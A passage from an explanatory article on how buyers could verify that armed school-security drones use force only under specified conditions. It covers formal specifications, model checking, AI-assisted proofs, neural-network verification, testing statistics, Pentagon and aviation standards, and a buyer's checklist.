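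Advisory rules can become binding if someone adopts them. A police department in Texas could put the UN test of necessity into its policy and discipline officers who failed to meet it. A school district could write the same test into its contract with a drone company, which would then owe the district more restraint than the Constitution requires.

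## What it would take to verify the controller

A school district can write into a contract that its drones may use force only when necessary, but no one can tell from the contract whether the software between the pilot's button and the gel nozzle works that way. A seller who promises that the machine uses force only when it should is making several claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

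A mathematical proof can settle whether the weapon stays locked until two people have approved, because that is a question of logic. Noticing a child behind the attacker is a matter of perception, so somebody has to test how often the software does it. Tests can also show whether the gel valve sticks, and drills can show how well pilots judge what they see. Somebody must judge afresh each time whether force against a particular person is legally justified.

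### A rule for the trigger

Engineers start from a specification, a precise statement of what the controller must and must never do. Neither Axon nor Campus Guardian Angel appears to have published one for an armed drone. For the gel nozzle, a district might want this rule:

*The weapon fires only if an authenticated operator commanded it to fire at this target within the last three seconds, a second person confirmed this within the same period, the link to the control room is live, and no other person is in the line of fire.*

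Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. In that notation, the rule becomes:

**G** [ fire(x) → ∃ a, b : a ≠ b ∧ **O**₃ command(a, x) ∧ **O**₃ confirm(b, x) ∧ link ∧ clear(x) ]

**G** means "at every moment" and **O**₃ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The arrow means "only if", ∃ means "there are" and ∧ means "and". So the weapon may fire at target x only if the link is live, the line of fire is clear, and, of two different people a and b, one commanded it and the other confirmed it in the last three seconds.

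This rule would let the controller fire ten bursts on a single command, because once a pilot has commanded a burst and a colleague has confirmed it, both conditions stay true for up to three seconds. Even if the software were proven to follow the rule, the person could still get ten times as much gel as anyone intended. The district should add a condition that the weapon has not fired since the command.

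The rule would also allow a drone that never fires. A district that wants the drone to stop an attacker needs another rule, for example that the weapon fires within half a second once all conditions hold. For a Taser, the district would also need a rule for ending the shock early, because the person may surrender before the five seconds are over.

The rule does not cover ramming, because no nozzle opens. Ramming is also much harder to call off. A controller can shut a valve in a fraction of a second, but a drone flying at 60 mph needs about 37 metres to stop if it brakes with a force equal to its own weight. If the link failed when the drone was 20 metres from a student, it would hit him unless it could swerve. A specification for the school drones would therefore need a speed limit near people, or a distance at which the pilot must renew the command.

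### What a proof can settle

The table divides the rule into parts. In each row, a proof can establish something useful about the software but leaves a question about the world outside it unanswered.

| Condition | What a proof can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | The controller rejects commands without valid credentials | Whether the right person is using them |
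| This target | The command and the shot carry the same target label | Whether the label is still on the same person |
| Last three seconds | Old commands expire | Whether the pilot's picture was already old |
| Confirmation | Two different accounts approved | Whether the second person looked for himself |
| Live link | The weapon locks when messages stop arriving | How often the link fails in that building |
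| Clear line of fire | The weapon locks when the software reports a bystander | Whether the software detects every bystander |

Better design can let a proof cover some of these questions. If video takes two seconds to reach Austin, a three-second-old command is based on a five-second-old picture. The drone could stamp each video frame with the time, and the pilot's command could include the stamp of the frame he was looking at. The controller could then calculate the picture's age using only its own clock, and engineers could prove that it will not fire if the picture is too old.

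The target label is harder to protect. If the tracking software switches to the wrong student, the label moves to that student and the rule still holds. The controller could require a new command whenever the tracker loses sight of someone, but this helps only when the tracker detects the loss.

Nobody can write a formula that defines "no other person in the line of fire" in terms of camera pixels. Engineers can define the line of fire as a cone in front of the nozzle and prove that the weapon locks whenever the software detects another person inside it. But the proof assumes that the software detects everyone, and only tests can support that assumption.

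The rule leaves out "imminent threat" because the term has no formal definition; whether a threat is imminent depends on all the circumstances. A seller could add a box for the pilot to tick, but a proof would show only that the pilot had ticked it. The seller could also substitute something measurable, such as a gun detector's score of at least 90%. A controller could follow that rule perfectly and still spray Taki Allen, because Omnilert's software, according to the students' lawsuit, gave that score to whatever he was holding outside Kenwood High School.

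### Checking the lock-out

The interlock, the part of the controller that keeps the weapon locked, is simple enough for a computer to check completely. One method is model checking. Engineers describe every state the interlock can be in and every event that can change it, and a program checks every state the interlock can reach for one where the weapon is unlocked when it should be locked.

For the sample rule, suppose the interlock keeps one timer for the command and one for the confirmation, each counting up to three seconds in tenths. With a setting for "no message", each timer has 32 possible values. The interlock also tracks four yes-or-no facts: whether the link is up, the line of fire is clear, the valve is open and the command has already been used. With two people in view, the command and the confirmation can each refer to either person. This gives 32 × 32 × 16 × 4 = 65,536 combinations,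 which an ordinary laptop can check in seconds.

When a model checker finds a fault, it prints the events that led to it. For example, a pilot might order a burst at one student, realise his mistake and select another, just before a colleague's confirmation for the first student arrives. A controller that doesn't check which student the confirmation was for would count it towards the second student and fire. Testers could run thousands of drills without the confirmation arriving in that tenth of a second, but the model checker tries every order of events.

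Model checking examines the engineers' description, and programmers can make mistakes when they turn that description into code. Engineers can also write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. The compiler that translates the code and the operating system that runs it could still introduce errors, but engineers have verified some of these too. *RAIN* (2026), a paper on generating such proofs with AI, cites the C compiler CompCert and the operating-system core seL4 as examples. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), provably correct software is already used in cryptography, operating systems and compilers, but verification remains rare in software that companies run in production.

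No proof about software covers a corroded valve or a wire connected to the wrong pin. The manufacturer has to test the valve by opening and closing it thousands of times, and an inspector has to check the wiring.

### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

Cost has been a major reason few companies prove their software correct. Specialists had to write the proofs by hand, and one difficult step could take hours or days.

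AI can now do much of that work. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They removed the human proofs from its core and asked the model to write new ones. A proof assistant checked each attempt and returned the exact error if it failed, and the model could retry up to 30 times. The model proved all 4,257 statements in about 380 hours of model time without expert help, 79% of them on the first attempt. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, mostly on easier material.

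At an average of only ten minutes per statement, the same job would have taken about 710 hours of scarce expert labour. The model might have memorised some of the human proofs, since copies were public, but Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. In under two hours, the model also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof assistant, although people had proved similar ones elsewhere.

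Verification costs are still falling. In October 2026, *RAIN* reported that its method cost 48.8% less than Claude Code running a cheap DeepSeek model and 17.3% less than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, with a similar success rate. A lock-out is far smaller than Iris, so a company that sells armed drones would now find it hard to argue that verifying its lock-out costs too much.

AI has done less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove. In the Iris experiment, people wrote every statement that the model proved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that generates specifications automatically, but adds the condition that they capture the intended behaviour. For an armed drone, that behaviour depends on what the school board and the police intend, as well as the programmers. An AI could easily prove that a controller follows the sample rule,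 including the rule's ten-burst mistake.

Buyers also need to check that the seller proved the right thing. The Iris experiment blocked a command that lets a proof skip a step, and it rejected any attempt that dropped or altered the original statement. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step method for verifying published algorithms with Claude Code and human review. It warns that the complete program must pass verification even if each piece has been proved. A district's expert could do both checks in an afternoon if the seller handed over the files.

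### A simple monitor over a complex controller

So far the controller has been ordinary code. A seller might instead use a neural network to steer the drone and keep the nozzle pointed at a moving person. The network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers learned from examples, so nobody can prove it correct by reading it line by line.

A runtime monitor, a small and separately checked program between the network and the weapon, can avoid this problem. The network may send a request to fire at a target many times a second. Each time, the monitor checks the command, the confirmation, the link and the line of fire, and opens the valve only if every condition holds. As long as power can reach the valve only through the monitor, engineers need to prove only that the monitor works correctly, however the network behaves.

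The monitor still needs information about bystanders. The seller could give it a separate heat or depth sensor and have it lock the weapon whenever anything except the target enters the cone. The sensor would not have to recognise people, so it could fail in fewer ways. But in a corridor full of running students, something else would nearly always be in the cone, so the weapon would stay locked while the attacker kept shooting. That would give the seller a reason to narrow the cone. The drone's own spray might also hide a bystander from both the sensor and the camera.

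Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is roughly true of a nozzle, but a monitor that cut the motors in mid-air could drop the drone onto someone. For flight, the monitor needs a tested fallback, such as braking and hovering, and it must intervene while there is still room to brake.

### What verified neural networks can guarantee

Researchers can also prove some facts about neural networks directly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between tools that do this. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs and a property that the output must have. A tool has to prove the property for every input in the range or produce a counterexample before time runs out.

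Suppose a gun detector correctly gives a low score to a photograph of a student with a phone. A researcher might ask whether changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% could trigger an alarm. A verification tool works through the network layer by layer to calculate an upper limit on the score any such picture could receive. If that limit is below the alarm threshold, the tool has ruled out an alarm for all of these pictures without running the network on each one. If the limit is too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again.

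This works best on small networks with few inputs. One standard test set in the competition consists of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Having few inputs lets engineers check a network's behavior across whole ranges of speed and distance. The method could therefore suit a network that steers a drone away from people. CORA, one of the competing tools, can also check a network while it controls a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance.

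Cameras produce far more inputs. The competition's largest image classifier has 138 million parameters and takes about 150,000 input values, and tools had an average of 20 minutes for each of the 18 problems based on it. Another network takes 1.2 million values, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains. Including a problem in the competition does not mean that any tool solved it. Ladner and colleagues write that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts".

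Faster tools would not remove the main limitation of these proofs, which usually cover only small changes to an existing picture. A different student in a different pose is too large a change. If a detector mistakes a clarinet for a rifle, a tool might even prove that the detector will keep making that mistake under slight changes in lighting.

The tools can be wrong too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the threshold can depend on the software that runs the network. The developer of one entrant, SobolBox, calls its positive verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are not proofs. A buyer who hears that a drone has "formally verified AI" should ask which property the seller proved, for which inputs and with which tool.

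The field is growing quickly. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner et al., *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven took part in 2026. AI is speeding up this work. Two researchers used Claude Code to build vibecheck, the tool that finished second in 2026, in two months.

### How many clean trials are enough

For perception and mechanics, a buyer has to rely on tests, and a clean record proves less than people expect. If a machine fails with probability p in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

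(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

A seller that wants to show its drone fails less than once in 10,000 uses needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the total to about 47,000. The table is based on ten-minute trials run by one team working eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed |
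|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 9 | Half a day |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6 working days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2½ years |

Even if all of Campus Guardian Angel's 25 reported demonstrations went perfectly and were a fair sample of real emergencies, its drones could still fail in one in nine emergencies.

A target of one wrongful spraying per 10,000 mistaken alarms is less extravagant than it may sound. If each of the country's 100,000 schools had one mistaken alarm a year, a system that met this target would still hurt about ten innocent people a year.

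Real emergencies will never provide enough test cases. At a rate of 30 shootings a year among 100,000 schools, an attack would happen at one of the nine schools in the current trials about once every 370 years on average. Mistaken alarms would be more frequent, but at one per school per year, the nine schools would need more than 3,300 years to collect 30,000.

Sellers therefore have to stage their trials, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the machine. A team that flew at the same mannequin in the same empty corridor 30,000 times would mainly learn about that corridor. The pilot in these trials also knows that there is an attacker and that nobody can get hurt.

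Buyers should ask for results by type of situation, because a good average can hide a dangerous weakness. If a plain-clothes deputy appeared in 1% of 30,000 trials without an error, the seller would have tested that case only 300 times. Even with no errors in those 300 trials, the drone could still attack one in every 100 plain-clothes deputies it encountered.

Some of this testing can be cheap. A laboratory could measure how often the software misses a bystander in the line of fire by filming actors in thousands of different scenes and running the software on the recordings, without firing anything. Each scene would count as roughly one test, even if it produced hundreds of video frames, because the frames are nearly identical. Simulators can run 30,000 flights overnight, but somebody must make enough real flights to check the simulator's predictions.

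Proof and testing work well together here. If engineers have proved that the weapon locks whenever the software reports a bystander, testers can focus on checking whether the software reports bystanders who are present.

### Intruders, updates and records

Anyone who takes over an armed drone has a weapon inside a school. A proof about credentials rules out some attacks, but it does not rule out a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a weakness in the update system. A buyer should have independent specialists attack the whole system, including the control room, and report to the buyer as well as the seller. The drone should also treat any sign of interference as a lost link and lock its weapon. Jamming the signal could then keep the drone from helping but could not make it fire.

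Updates create a different problem, because evidence about the old software may not hold for the new version. Re-verifying the interlock may soon be routine. Computers can recheck a proof with little computation, and *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that AI agents can rewrite a program to run faster and prove that the new version is still correct. But the seller would have to repeat the perception tests after retraining the detector's neural network, because an update that teaches it to recognise clarinets could make it worse at recognising phones. A district could refuse to let any new version fly until it had seen the results.

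The district also has to know that the software on the drone is the version the laboratory tested. A program has a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even a single character. If the laboratory publishes the fingerprint of the version it tested, the district can compare it with the fingerprint of the software on the drone.

The same technique can protect the records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who deletes or edits one breaks the chain. The company could still rebuild the whole chain if it held the only copy, so the district should receive the latest fingerprint every day. The log should contain each command and confirmation, the video frame the pilot was looking at, the software version and every shot the monitor blocked. Blocked shots deserve special attention because they will probably be more common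 than injuries and can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Outsiders can use a log to check that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was true when the software made it, so they also need access to the machine. The Axon board wanted an independent audit of any aiming software. A district could extend that audit to the lock-out and let the testers choose their own scenes and publish what they find.

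### What the Pentagon, airlines and carmakers have to show

The U.S. Department of Defense has rules for much of this in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers lethal and non-lethal force and so would apply to a military drone with pepper gel. The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, protection against tampering, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. After a software change, the department must test again to check that critical safety features have not degraded.

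Under the directive, weapons that choose their own targets generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, including those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, but there is no such exemption for force against people. Piloted weapons don't need this review, but they still have to go through the testing. As in the UN talks, a general class such as "anyone holding a gun" would not count as a target that a human had selected.

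The directive has weaknesses even as a military rule. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure, so it is unclear whether 300 clean trials are enough or 30,000 are needed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, although a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires notification of such waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

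The directive may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a replacement. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a Senate bill would write some of the testing rules into law and make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

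CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that, in the revision, the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. If a similar rule applied in schools, the gun detector, the route planner and the pilot's display would undergo the same tests as the nozzle.

Unlike the Pentagon, civil aviation regulators set a numerical limit. A failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this through flight alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Regulators therefore rely on backup systems, analysis of how parts can fail, and a record that links each piece of critical software to a requirement and a test.

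Developers of driverless cars often gather this kind of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They have to state their assumptions so that critics can challenge them. A safety case for the Deltona drones would have to argue, for example, that pilots can distinguish a deputy from an attacker in those hallways, and cite the drills that support this claim. UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, is voluntary. Driverless cars also drive every day, so their developers can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. School drones stay in a box most of the time, so they produce little data for a similar comparison.

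None of these systems protects a student at Deltona. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, and the billion-hour standard applies to aircraft that carry passengers. No American law appears to require a police department or school to produce a safety case, or to have anyone verify the controller, before it arms a drone. The Federal Aviation Administration could demand such evidence before authorising an armed drone under section 363, but that would not help indoors if the section does not apply there. States that pay for trials could make the evidence a condition of the grant, but until they do, the buyer has to ask for it.

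### What a buyer should ask for

- The full specification, including rules for ramming, for stopping and for a lost link.
- A machine-checked proof that the complete lock-out follows the specification, with a list of its assumptions and the files needed to run the check again.
- An inspection showing that nothing can open the valve except through the lock-out.
- Test results for each type of situation, with the number of trials and failures, from a laboratory that the buyer chose.
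- The report of an independent security test.
- The fingerprint of the software that the laboratory tested, and a promise that no other version will fly without new tests.
- Tamper-evident records of every launch, with the latest fingerprint going to the buyer each day.
- The right to test the drones without notice, publish the results and ground the fleet.
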